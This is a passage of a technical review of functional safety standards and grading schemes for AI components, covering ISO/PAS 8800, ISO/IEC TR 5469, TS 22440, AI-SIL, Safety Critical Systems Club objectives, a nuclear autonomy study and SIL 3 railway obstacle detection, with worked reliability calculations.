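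ISO/PAS 8800 relies on the older standards to divide the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for its components. Werling and colleagues, whose framework supported the approval of a BMW that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, argue that those standards don't explain how to do this when the driver is no longer watching the road. Their argument extends Nolte and colleagues' point about tracing requirements from the car to a component. *The missing link* (2022) had earlier found the same gap in safety cases for automated driving, which lacked an argument connecting requirements for the system to the performance of its perception components.

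BMW's approach models how component errors combine. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same person is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. The smaller test is enough only if the failures are independent. If heavy rain makes two sensors miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails ten times as often as calculated.

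The Qualcomm study of 2026 gives examples of project-specific thresholds. The software that decides whether the car is on a motorway must be right at least 99 per cent of the time in normal conditions, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must update its confidence at least five times a second, and the car must alert the driver and slow down if confidence drops below 0.80. If tests show more dangerous events than the acceptable limit, for example one per million kilometres, the developers tighten the thresholds and test again.

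These numbers are illustrative, but they show how easily thresholds can conflict. A detector that gives five answers a second gives 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 per cent permits 1,800 of those to be wrong, while the other limit permits one false classification in the same period. The two limits agree only if all the wrong answers come in one unbroken six-minute run. Demonstrating a rate of one event per million kilometres with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million kilometres without any event. Developers who change the thresholds may have to start again.

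Two other papers find gaps in how the document covers AI. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in automated driving, but finds that the existing standards together don't cover all the weaknesses of neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in cars. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, or whether a model pursues what people want. The safety argument in that paper deals with another hazard, steering that comes too late because the model takes too long to answer. Measuring recall on stored images would not reveal this delay.

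## ISO/IEC TR 5469: classes of AI technology and levels of use

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, sets out a scheme for any industry, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles. ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, eleven months before ISO/PAS 8800. Their joint committee on AI prepared it with experts from the group responsible for IEC 61508. India has adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

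The scheme classifies each use of AI by usage level, which describes how the AI relates to a safety function, and by technology class, which describes how far safety standards can cover the technology. Together, the level and class indicate whether developers can rely on existing standards, need extra measures, or have no known way to make the AI safe enough.

### Six usage levels

The right-hand column below applies the definitions to the blade guard.

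| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A camera network stops the blade when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the camera lens for dirt |
| B1 | Helps only with development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that decides when to cut the power |
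| B2 | Helps only with development, and the function cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to design a display that shows whether the cover is open |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A scheduling program decides how often workers clean the blade |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have isolated it | A program on a separate computer counts finished pieces |

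The line between A1 and A2 matters less than it seems. If the network overlooks dirt on the lens, the camera may miss every hand until someone cleans the lens. The working group notes that the evaluation of a diagnostic function can depend on whether safety relies on it or it is one minor safeguard among many.

Using AI at level C can also have serious consequences. TR 5469 gives the example of an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose an AI controller takes over the reactor vessel that would burst once in ten years without protection, and dangerous pressure now builds up once in two years. To keep bursts to one in 5,000 years, the protection may fail on only one in 2,500 occasions instead of one in 500. The AI is still outside the safety function, but it has raised the requirement for the conventional protection from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

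### Three technology classes

A technology belongs to class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards are not enough by themselves, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. It belongs to class III if the existing standards don't work and no other known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

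The class depends largely on whether people can check what the component has learned. The working group distinguishes a model, such as the structure of a neural network, from its parameters, the numbers that training produces. A straight line that predicts a brake's stopping time from its temperature has only two parameters. An engineer can set them by hand, or fit them to data and then check them, so the line can belong to class I. The parameters of a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand and verify, which probably puts the network in class II or III.

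One component can contain parts from different classes. The software libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be class I, because reviewers can check them like any other program.

The boundary between classes II and III is harder to apply because it depends on what engineers currently know. If someone published a convincing method for verifying hand detectors, an existing detector could move from class III to class II without any change to its weights. Possible methods for class II include extra testing, conventional supervision or back-up systems, and redundant networks. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on a draft of the report, list ways to make redundant networks differ, such as using separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. These differences may prevent some shared mistakes, but they don't prove that the networks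 fail independently.

### Combining the level and the class

For class I technology, developers can follow the existing standards' approach to risk reduction, whatever the usage level. For class III technology, the working group knew of no adequate methods at any level from A1 to C. Class II technology at those levels needs what the table in TR 5469 calls an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers have to assemble from existing standards and later chapters of TR 5469.

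Level D is the only level where the existing approach applies to every class of AI technology, because the protection comes from isolating the AI and doesn't depend on verifying what it has learned. The table also allows a system at level D to keep learning in use, whereas systems at levels A1 to C may learn only during development.

The straight line for the brake, used as a diagnostic inside the safety system, is a class I technology at level A2, so its developers can follow IEC 61508. The camera network that stops the blade is at level A1. If its developers can find methods that reduce the risk sufficiently, it is class II and they may proceed. Otherwise it is class III, and they have no accepted way to proceed. The scheme sets out what follows from each class but includes no test for deciding which class applies.

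The remaining example is an AI system that predicts how hydrogen will spread through a confined space, to show operators where the danger is. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places it at level D, which permits any class of technology and lets the system keep learning in use. This seems right if the operators would act the same way without the prediction. But if they delay an evacuation because the screen shows the gas moving away from them, a wrong prediction could defeat a protective measure. The system would then belong at level C or higher, where a class III technology has no accepted route and the system may not learn in use.

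None of these levels or classes corresponds to a SIL or a failure rate. A network that protects fingers from a small blade and one that keeps people away from a heavy robot are both at level A1, although the hazard analysis might require SIL 1 for the first and SIL 3 for the second. According to its introduction, TR 5469 gives a qualitative overview of the relative risks of different combinations of class and level, but the entry for class II is the same at all five levels from A1 to C, so it doesn't rank those levels.

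TR 5469 is also purely informative. It describes an example classification and sets no requirements for manufacturers. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) points out that this status matters less outside the standards committees, because courts and other organisations treat even informative IEC documents as a guide to what the profession regards as proper practice.

### Choosing acceptance criteria in three stages

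Developers can use the working group's three-stage realisation principle to find the "appropriate set of requirements" for a class II component. The first stage is data acquisition. The second is knowledge induction, which includes training and can also draw on human knowledge. The third is processing and generation of outputs, in which the trained system responds to new inputs.

At each stage, the developers first choose desirable properties, such as robustness. They then identify the questions that each property raises, select methods for answering them, and set acceptance criteria for the results. For the blade camera, part of the work might look like this:

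| Stage | Desirable property | Question | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Images that represent real use | Are there enough gloved hands in poor light? | Compare the data with recordings from the factory | Each kind of hand is at least as common as in the recordings |
| Knowledge induction | Robustness | Does the network still detect a hand when the light changes? | Train on images with altered lighting and test on new ones | The miss rate in poor light stays below a set limit |
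| Processing and output | Timely detection | How long can a hand go undetected? | Test the network on video | The network never misses a hand in more than three images in a row |

The last criterion follows from the requirement that the blade stop within one second. If the brake needs 0.6 seconds, 0.4 seconds remain to detect the hand. At ten images a second, a hand that appears just after one image may not be captured until the next, 0.1 seconds later. If the network then misses it in three images and detects it in the fourth, the 0.4 seconds have passed, leaving no time for computing. A real design would need a faster camera or a stricter limit.

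Egawa and Mariani give examples of criteria for pixels, images, sequences of images and whole data sets. The choice among them can decide whether a component passes. If hands cover 1 per cent of the pixels in a test, a network that never reports a hand gets 99 per cent of the pixels right. A criterion for single images would expose that failure, but checking whether the blade stops in time requires a criterion for sequences.

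Finally, the developers combine their criteria in an overall argument, such as an assurance case, which must show that the criteria fit general principles of acceptable risk. The working group names several, including ALARP, which requires developers to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Another, known by its French initials as GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

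The classification leaves out the failure rate, but the choice of principle can make it a requirement again. Under GAMAB, a camera that replaces the hinged cover would have to protect workers at least as well as the cover did. If the old interlock met its SIL 2 target, the camera's developers would again need about 340 years of failure-free testing. TR 5469 helps them organise the evidence but doesn't reduce the amount they need.

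### Criticism from KAN

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, criticised both parts of the classification in 2022, while TR 5469 was still a draft. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, appeared in the newsletter of KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. They valued the draft's account of AI risks and countermeasures but wanted more discussion of the classification, partly because ISO and IEC already planned to base later documents on the report.

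One objection to the usage levels is that they ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A possible reply is that IEC 61508 already deals with that risk, because the hazard analysis sets the SIL before anyone chooses a technology. The usage level would then add information about the AI's role without replacing the SIL. But for the two to work together, someone would have to specify how the requirements for a class II component at level A1 differ between SIL 1 and SIL 3, which TR 5469 doesn't do.

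Steimers and Bömer also object that the classes depend only on compliance with existing or future safety standards, and not on the features of the technology itself. The working group was writing the report because existing standards had failed to address AI, so compliance with them is a poor measure of how risky a particular kind of AI is.

That objection goes too far for the published version, whose discussion of parameters connects class I to a feature of the technology itself, namely whether people can understand and verify what it has learned. The objection is much stronger for classes II and III, which differ only in whether suitable methods exist.

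Steimers and Bömer suggest basing the assessment of the technology on the report's eighth chapter, which discusses properties that make AI risky, such as a high degree of automation, a complex environment and decisions that people can't understand. In one example, a self-driving car slows down on black ice. The driver hasn't noticed the ice, doesn't understand why the car is slowing down, and takes control. A classification based on these properties would treat an unexplained decision as a hazard in itself, which the usage levels and classes do not. The published report describes the properties as highly relevant to the classification but gives no rule for deriving a level or class from them.

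### Ladkin and the adaptive aircraft

Ladkin doubts that the description of AI underlying the scheme fits all the systems the scheme is meant to cover. In the wording he quotes, apparently from a draft, an AI system combines a model, which holds the knowledge, with an algorithm, which uses that knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can often check it with the methods of IEC 61508.

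His counterexample is adaptive flight control. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost the use of all its control surfaces, and the crew had to steer it with engine thrust alone. NASA later developed a system for a similar aircraft that let pilots use their normal controls while a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands. In the early 2000s, it tested a related system on the NF-15B, a modified fighter. That system was meant to let the pilot fly normally after battle damage disabled some control surfaces, and to improve certain manoeuvres.

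In such an aircraft, the neural network is part of the controller and helps turn information about the aircraft and its surroundings into commands for the control surfaces and engines. The controller outputs actions instead of predictions, and it doesn't query a separate store of knowledge. It also differs from a software library because a wrong command can directly cause an accident. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

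Part of this argument depends on the draft wording. Ladkin acknowledges that a prediction was only one example of an output, and he did not examine others. The published version divides the system differently. The parameters hold what the system has learned, the model calculates an output from the parameters and the inputs, and safety depends on both. This division describes a neural controller reasonably well if its parameters stay fixed.

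Ladkin's conclusion holds for adaptive controllers, which change their parameters during flight. At level A1, where a flight controller with a safety function would belong, the table permits only learning before use. A later chapter of TR 5469 is less strict and recommends only very careful consideration before using such systems at levels A to C. The working group also notes that its diagram of the three stages leaves out the feedback loops of systems that change the real world, and adaptive controllers work through such loops. The working group does not seem to have replied publicly to Ladkin or to KAN.

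### From report to specification

ISO and IEC are now developing a successor, TS 22440, which can contain requirements because it is a technical specification. BSI's original proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, says that industries find it difficult to adopt AI because the general safety standards don't cover it comprehensively. It lists the example classification and the three-stage principle among the results of TR 5469, and says that the developers of ISO/PAS 8800 had already taken inspiration from that report.

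The new document will have three parts, containing requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the requirements will cover risk factors, methods and system architectures, among other topics. The requirements will apply to the same three situations as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Developers are meant to use the document alongside their industry's functional safety standards.

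Both parts of the classification appear to remain in some form in the draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440. *ISO IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), the consultancy Reynolds & Moore's announcement of a June 2026 webinar on the draft, lists the concepts SWTC, AUL, AISC and AIP. AUL probably stands for "AI usage level" and SWTC for "software technology class". The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses similar classes, and TS 22440 is presumably the separate specification it requires for the second class.

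The published scopes of TS 22440 don't mention a SIL or a failure rate. If developers have to use it alongside existing standards, the SIL will presumably still come from the hazard analysis. Part 1 would be an advance if it specified the evidence that a class II component needs at each SIL, because developers could then no longer choose an "appropriate set" of requirements as they saw fit.

The work is taking a long time. National bodies had until April 2026 to comment on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and in October the hydrogen study still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. According to a talk abstract on exida's website, progress is slower than expected. The abstract raises the question of whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether engineers have yet to discover crucial ones. The title of a 2025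 conference paper on TR 5469 by Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues is pessimistic: *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

### AI functions below SIL 1

Engineers also disagree about AI that is too unreliable for any SIL. A rarely used function that fails one in eight times it is needed misses the SIL 1 limit of one in ten, but it still prevents most of the accidents it is meant to prevent. Learned components could reach this lower level of reliability much more easily than SIL 2 or 3, so the rules for it may affect many of the first products.

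Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the disagreement in a message to a mailing list, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, in the week the working group met in Sydney. He wrote that some people would prefer not to regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 too strongly. He was concerned that developers put some data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. He would ask them to manage their requirements and versions properly and to provide solid proof that the concept works, and he presented this as the direction of the work on TS 22440.

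One reasonable argument for light rules is that an imperfect safeguard is often better than none, and expensive requirements could keep it off the market. Kindermann thinks an engineer who used AI in a safety system today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that engineers might one day have to defend not using AI that would have prevented an accident.

But a weak safeguard becomes more dangerous when designers rely on it to reduce protection elsewhere. Suppose they add an AI system to the original reactor vessel, where dangerous pressure builds up once in ten years. The AI cuts the heating when it detects trouble, and they believe it fails one time in eight. If it fails independently of the conventional protection, the designers can now let that protection fail 1.6 per cent of the times it is needed instead of 0.2 per cent, which lowers its requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 1. But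 if the AI actually fails half the time, the vessel will burst on average once in 1,250 years instead of once in 5,000.

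## AI-SIL: adjusting the level for the complexity of the task

TR 5469 classifies an AI component's role and technology, but it doesn't specify how much more evidence a SIL 3 function needs than a SIL 1 function. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposed a grade, the AI-SIL, that combines the SIL of the safety function with the complexity of the task the AI performs.

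An ordinary SIL does not account for this complexity. Suppose that one SIL 2 function uses a straight line to predict a brake's stopping time from its temperature, and another uses a neural network to detect hands in camera images. Both require the same level of rigour, although engineers can check the line across its whole range in an afternoon and could never test the network on every possible picture of a hand.

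### From SIL to AI-SIL

*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method. Engineers first divide the safety function into conventional parts and parts that use AI. In the blade guard, the network that detects hands is an AI part, while the controller and the brake are conventional. The engineers then assess the complexity of the AI part's inputs, called entropy, and of its outputs, called non-determinism. These two factors and the SIL determine the AI-SIL.

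The two factors can vary separately, as these examples show.

| Task of the AI part | Variety of inputs | Range of acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a brake's stopping time from its temperature | Low | Narrow |
| Detect a hand in a picture | High | Narrow |
| Schedule the cleaning of three machines | Low | Wide |
| Steer a robot through a crowded workshop | High | Wide |

In information theory, entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is. If a signal takes its i-th possible value with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A switch that is open half the time has an entropy of 1 bit per reading, and one that is open 1 per cent of the time has 0.08 bits. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can have up to 80,000 bits. Doubling the resolution in both directions raises this maximum to 320,000 bits, even though the camera still has to detect the same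 hands. The bit count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, so engineers have to judge how much the scenes themselves vary.

Non-determinism also needs a careful definition, because a fixed network is strictly deterministic. The factor is more useful if it describes the task, for example by how many answers would be acceptable for one input. Whether a hand is near the blade has one correct answer, but a robot can take many safe paths around a person, so testers can't simply compare its path with a single correct one.

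Basing the grade on the task is useful when models change often. Joyce and colleagues, three of whom had worked on AI-SIL, expect developers to update AI models every few months or even weeks, whereas conventional software went years between changes. Retraining the hand detector changes neither the hazard nor the variety of hands, so its AI-SIL could stay the same, though the developers would still need new evidence that the retrained network meets it.

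When the complexity of a task raises a component's AI-SIL, the component needs more rigorous development and checking to meet the same failure target. Suppose the complexity of the hand detector's task raised it from SIL 2 to AI-SIL 3. The blade would cause the same injury as before, so the tolerable rate would remain one dangerous failure per million hours. A supplier who advertised the detector as "level 3" without explaining this would make it sound ten times safer than the target requires.

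More rigour helps only if there are suitable methods to apply. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on a German research project, sketches how standards could supply these methods. For each kind of AI, a standard would define the development steps and list the measures required for each step at each SIL. The paper adds the demanding condition that the measures for a given SIL should work as well for AI as the traditional measures at that SIL do for programmed software.

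### More work for the same objectives

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B) grades assurance work by criticality. The document, by a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, lists objectives for three parts of a design. For a single computation, such as classifying an image, developers must acquire and control their data appropriately. The architecture around the computation must tolerate inputs unlike those in training. For the whole platform, such as a car, developers must define what counts as acceptably safe behaviour.

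An appendix illustrates how the work could increase with criticality, using two levels for the objectives on computations. "Basic" is the likely minimum for almost any use and suits a computation whose errors matter little, for instance because a high-integrity subsystem monitors it. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. For the objective on data, developers at the Basic level document how they acquired the data. At Very High, they also record information about the data, verify the collection software, and check outside data for inaccuracies and deliberate tampering.

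The level depends on the computation's role, so the same network can need different amounts of work in different machines. A hand detector that is the only protection against a dangerous blade would be close to Very High. If the designers kept the hinged cover and its switch as an independent safeguard, Basic might be enough. The definitions of Basic and Very High don't mention how difficult the task is, which AI-SIL takes into account.

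### A network that calculates the achievable SIL

Klüver and colleagues' model takes scores for the work already done and calculates which SIL the system can achieve, whereas AI-SIL and the Club's levels indicate how much work a component needs. The team includes Kindermann of Pepperl+Fuchs, who described the dispute about AI below SIL 1, and an engineer from the testing company TÜV Nord.

The method uses 44 requirements, such as robustness, explainability and the absence of outside access to the system. Experts wrote four ideal profiles, one each for SIL 1, 2 and 3 and one for systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. A user scores a new system on the same requirements, mostly from 0 to 1, and a small neural network compares the scores with each profile.

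The network does not learn from examples of safe and unsafe systems. Its weights come directly from the experts' profiles. After rescaling all values to lie between −1 and 1, it calculates for each requirement

x = 0.1 × weight × value in the profile × score of the system,

and adds up x/(1 + |x|) over all 44. The weight is 0.5 for general requirements and 1 for explainability and others that the experts consider decisive. The profile with the highest total is one answer. The network also measures the distance between the system's scores and each profile, and the closest profile is a second answer. If the two answers differ, the result is inconclusive.

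The table shows some of the scores for four example systems. A high score for complexity counts against a system.

| Requirement | Rule-based program | Simple network with explanations | Deep network with partial explanations | Deep network without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Coding standards | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
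| Deterministic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| High complexity | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Diverse design | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Used only for diagnosis | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Channels in the whole system | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Result** | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 by distance, unsuitable by total | Unsuitable |

The most surprising result is that the simple network reaches SIL 2 with a score of zero for hazard and risk analysis, the step that determines which SIL a function requires. The simple network is also the same type of network as the one assessing it.

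Unlike the other deep network, the one with partial explanations also has a diverse design, follows coding standards more closely and is used only for diagnosis. The comparison therefore can't show how much the explanations contributed to its better result.

### Would two assessors reach the same level?

Klüver and colleagues' network always produces the same answer from the same scores, so any disagreement comes from the people who choose the profiles and the scores. For example, their table gives the deep network without explanations 0.8 for constant behaviour and 0 for being deterministic, although they describe constant behaviour as software always behaving the same, "as deterministic". An assessor who knew that the deep network's weights were fixed might reasonably give it 1 for both. Klüver and colleagues acknowledge that subjective influences remain because no broad group of experts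 chose and rated the requirements.

With AI-SIL, assessors could disagree about where to divide the function as well as about its complexity. If a conventional program crops each picture to the area around the blade, the network's task becomes easier because the rest of the workshop is no longer in the picture. But a designer could also split the detector into ten small networks, for bare hands, gloved hands and so on, and argue that each has a simple task, even though together they would still have to detect every kind of hand. Assessors would need a rule for rating the combined task to agree.

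The Safety Critical Systems Club deliberately uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that its objectives apply in many industries. Users have to explain and justify how they interpret these words. Two assessors would probably agree on whether a document describing the data collection exists, but they might disagree on whether the data are appropriate. The two levels are only an illustration. The working group expects practitioners to devise their own schemes, with levels in between if needed, so one company's "High" could require less than another's "Medium".

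A trial could settle much of this. Several teams would independently grade the same ten components, and the organisers would count how often the grades matched. Where the grades differed, the teams' notes would show which definitions needed more work.

### Does a higher level mean fewer dangerous failures?

Even for traditional software, the link between rigour and a failure rate is only a convention, and a new scheme for AI can't simply adopt it. Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about SILs.

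The German report expresses doubt that anyone can make the link in practice. Its example is SIL 4, where a rarely used function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. To justify a list of AI measures for that level, engineers would have to show that networks developed with those measures fail that rarely, or at least no more often than programmed software developed to the same SIL.

Klüver and colleagues describe AI-SIL as a proposal and report no failure data for it or for their own model. They validated the model by entering the four ideal profiles as if they were new systems, and the network recognised each one. This confirms that the network stored the experts' opinions correctly, but not that the opinions are right. In a simpler test, it reproduced the safety grade that established software had calculated for an energy storage system. But that grade follows from a fixed decision tree,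 and no such tree exists for the 44 requirements.

Some of the results follow directly from the profiles. The experts gave deep learning a value of zero in the SIL 3 profile because they read IEC 61508 as excluding it. When the model then rates a deep network as unsuitable, the result partly reflects their reading of the standard and is not new evidence about how often the network fails.

The Safety Critical Systems Club has more practical experience. After several projects had used an earlier version of its guidance, the working group reworded one objective and dropped another that was no longer needed. It also compared the objectives with other guidance, including AMLAS, the method behind the SMIRK safety case. It found no significant gaps when it compared them with the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. But it says that the objectives have a much stronger basis in theory than in practice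 and are not yet "proven through use". It has even less confidence in the activities it assigns to the two levels.

Engineers could test whether a higher level means fewer failures without first proving a very low failure rate. Suppose components at one level fail once in 100 demands and components at the next level once in 1,000. In 1,000 separate demands on each, the first component would fail about ten times and the second about once, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Engineers would need to compare several components at each level, since any one pair could differ for unrelated reasons. The test would again become very long at the strictest levels, but if a scheme failed it at the lower levels, engineers would have little reason to trust the scheme at the higher ones.

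### Can good scores hide a weakness?

In Klüver and colleagues' model, a system can fail one requirement completely and still keep most of its total. A single requirement can add at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, to a profile's total, and a score of zero can subtract the same amount. A system that matches the SIL 3 profile exactly has a total of 2.68. If its developers had done no hazard analysis but met every other requirement perfectly, the total would fall by no more than 0.18, leaving at least 93 per cent of the full SIL 3 total.

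The user can still see the missing analysis in an accompanying chart, which compares each requirement's contribution with the SIL 3 profile and marks the simple network's hazard analysis in red. But the result is still SIL 2, and someone who receives only the result won't know about the gap. A minimum score for each essential requirement would solve this, much as the weakest part limits the rigour of a conventional safety function. The totals don't help, because an exact match with the SIL 2 profile scores 0.82, less than the 1.26 for an exact match with SIL 1.

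AI-SIL could underrate a task's complexity if an assessor averaged the ratings for input and output. The hand detector, for example, has extremely varied inputs but only two possible answers, "hand" and "no hand". Averaging would let the simple output offset the difficult input, although a missed hand is just as dangerous when there are only two answers. Taking the higher of the two ratings would avoid this.

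The Safety Critical Systems Club expects separate evidence for each objective, so excellent hardware can't make up for poor data as it could in a total score. Developers may argue that an objective needs only superficial treatment in their application. A weak argument could still hide a problem, but a reviewer would at least know which objective to question.

### Levels of autonomy for nuclear sites

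The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a broader study of AI from the safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) proposes autonomy levels but no integrity level for AI. It mainly describes features that make AI easier or harder to adopt on a nuclear site, such as how well the surrounding system tolerates the AI's failures, whether people or other software can intervene, and how the system changes over time.

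An autonomy level can't replace a SIL, because a system's independence doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A robot that surveys an empty building and a vehicle that carries nuclear material across a site might both navigate without help, but a collision would have very different consequences. A program that only advises operators has little autonomy, but its errors can still be dangerous if the operators have no other way to check the state of the plant.

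Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its human operators, before focusing on the hazards of the AI component. It also assumes that training ends before the system enters service. If a system kept learning, its developers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers usually infeasible.

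## Railway obstacle detection against a SIL 3 target

Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks that people and cars can't easily reach. Ordinary freight lines are open and have level crossings, so a driverless freight train needs a system that detects people, fallen trees and cars on the track ahead. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate whether such a system could meet a SIL 3 failure rate with detectors that each miss one obstacle in 25. They conclude that it could, using cameras alone, and that railways could certify such trains today. Their result depends on the detectors missing different obstacles.

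### What the existing standards still cover

Three European standards, EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, govern safety-critical railway systems. They still cover most of the driverless train, because the safety-critical part of the design uses AI only for perception. A conventional program, the kernel, decides when to brake. If the detector reports a distant obstacle, the kernel slows the train with its normal brakes to give the obstacle time to move away, and stops the train if it doesn't. If the obstacle is too close for that, the kernel applies the emergency brakes. Engineers can specify these braking rules in advance. The signalling system keeps other trains off the route, so the detector only has to look for things that shouldn't be there.

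The detector itself needs other standards because the three European ones give no guidance on checking a function whose behaviour depends on training data. EN 50129 also accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, which excludes a network's misses because they are systematic. Peleska and colleagues therefore add ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, because both allow for errors that remain after training. ANSI/UL 4600 sets no failure rates for the SILs, so the target rate has to come from another source.

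They limit the train to 120 km/h because they know of no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. Even at that speed, a train braking at 0.5 m/s² needs about 1,100 metres to stop, whereas BSI's stop-sign detector only had to work within 80 metres.

### From a 4 per cent miss rate to SIL 3

Railway engineers express the target as a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable rate of a hazard per hour and per function. Here the hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Peleska and colleagues set this rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They would keep a driver on trains that carry dangerous goods.

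The system has six detectors in three pairs. The two detectors in a pair have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One can be a neural network and the other a conventional image-processing program, or both can be networks with different training. Each pair has a voter that reports an obstacle if either detector does. Another voter compares the results from the three pairs and stops the train unless they all agree. Unless a voter fails, the system misses an obstacle only if all six detectors miss it.

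Peleska and colleagues assume that each detector misses 4 per cent of obstacles and that the system encounters an obstacle or a badly degraded image twice in 24 hours. If the detectors fail independently, the hazard rate for n detectors is (2/24) × 0.04ⁿ per hour.

| Arrangement | Probability of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One pair | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
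| Two pairs | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three pairs | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Three pairs do almost 300 times better than the target and would also meet the SIL 4 limit. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) first presented the calculation and gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one pair. The later figure of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ is the correct product of the stated inputs.

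Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors and in the voter within a pair, and found that these matter little compared with missed obstacles. But their formula for the whole system leaves out the voter that compares the pairs. If that voter only just met SIL 4, it could fail dangerously 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is about 30 times the calculated rate for the detectors but still within the SIL 3 target.

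The inputs are uncertain. The 4 per cent figure is based on published results for image recognition in general, not on tests with obstacles a kilometre down the track. But the result is not very sensitive to this figure. Six independent detectors that each missed 10 per cent of obstacles would still meet the target, at 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The drawback of this arrangement is false alarms. If each detector independently reported an obstacle in 2 per cent of images of a clear track, at least one of the six would be wrong in 11 per cent of those images. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better detectors would allow the train to continue when only two of the three pairs report a clear track. Under their other assumptions, each detector would then have to miss no more than 2.5 per cent of obstacles.

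### Estimating the error rate of one network

The simplest test is to show a network n randomly chosen images of obstacles and count the misses. If p is the measured miss rate, Peleska and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the true rate as

p + 1/(2n) + z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is 3.09 for 99.9 per cent confidence. To keep this limit within 0.1 percentage points of a measured rate of 4 per cent, they need 367,702 images.

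They distrust this test because images that look varied to a person may not exercise all parts of the network. They prefer to divide the images into equivalence classes. All the images in a class show the same kinds of obstacle and get the same answer, and any one of them can gradually become any other without changing that answer. These classes come from the network's arithmetic, unlike the cells that Dong and colleagues defined from the data.

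The sample size then depends on how many images it takes to find every class. In a worked example, Peleska and colleagues assume ten kinds of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. They assume three classes of misses and three of false alarms for each combination, or 330 classes in all. If misses and false alarms each make up 2 per cent of the images, spread evenly over their classes, each class appears in about one in 8,250 images.

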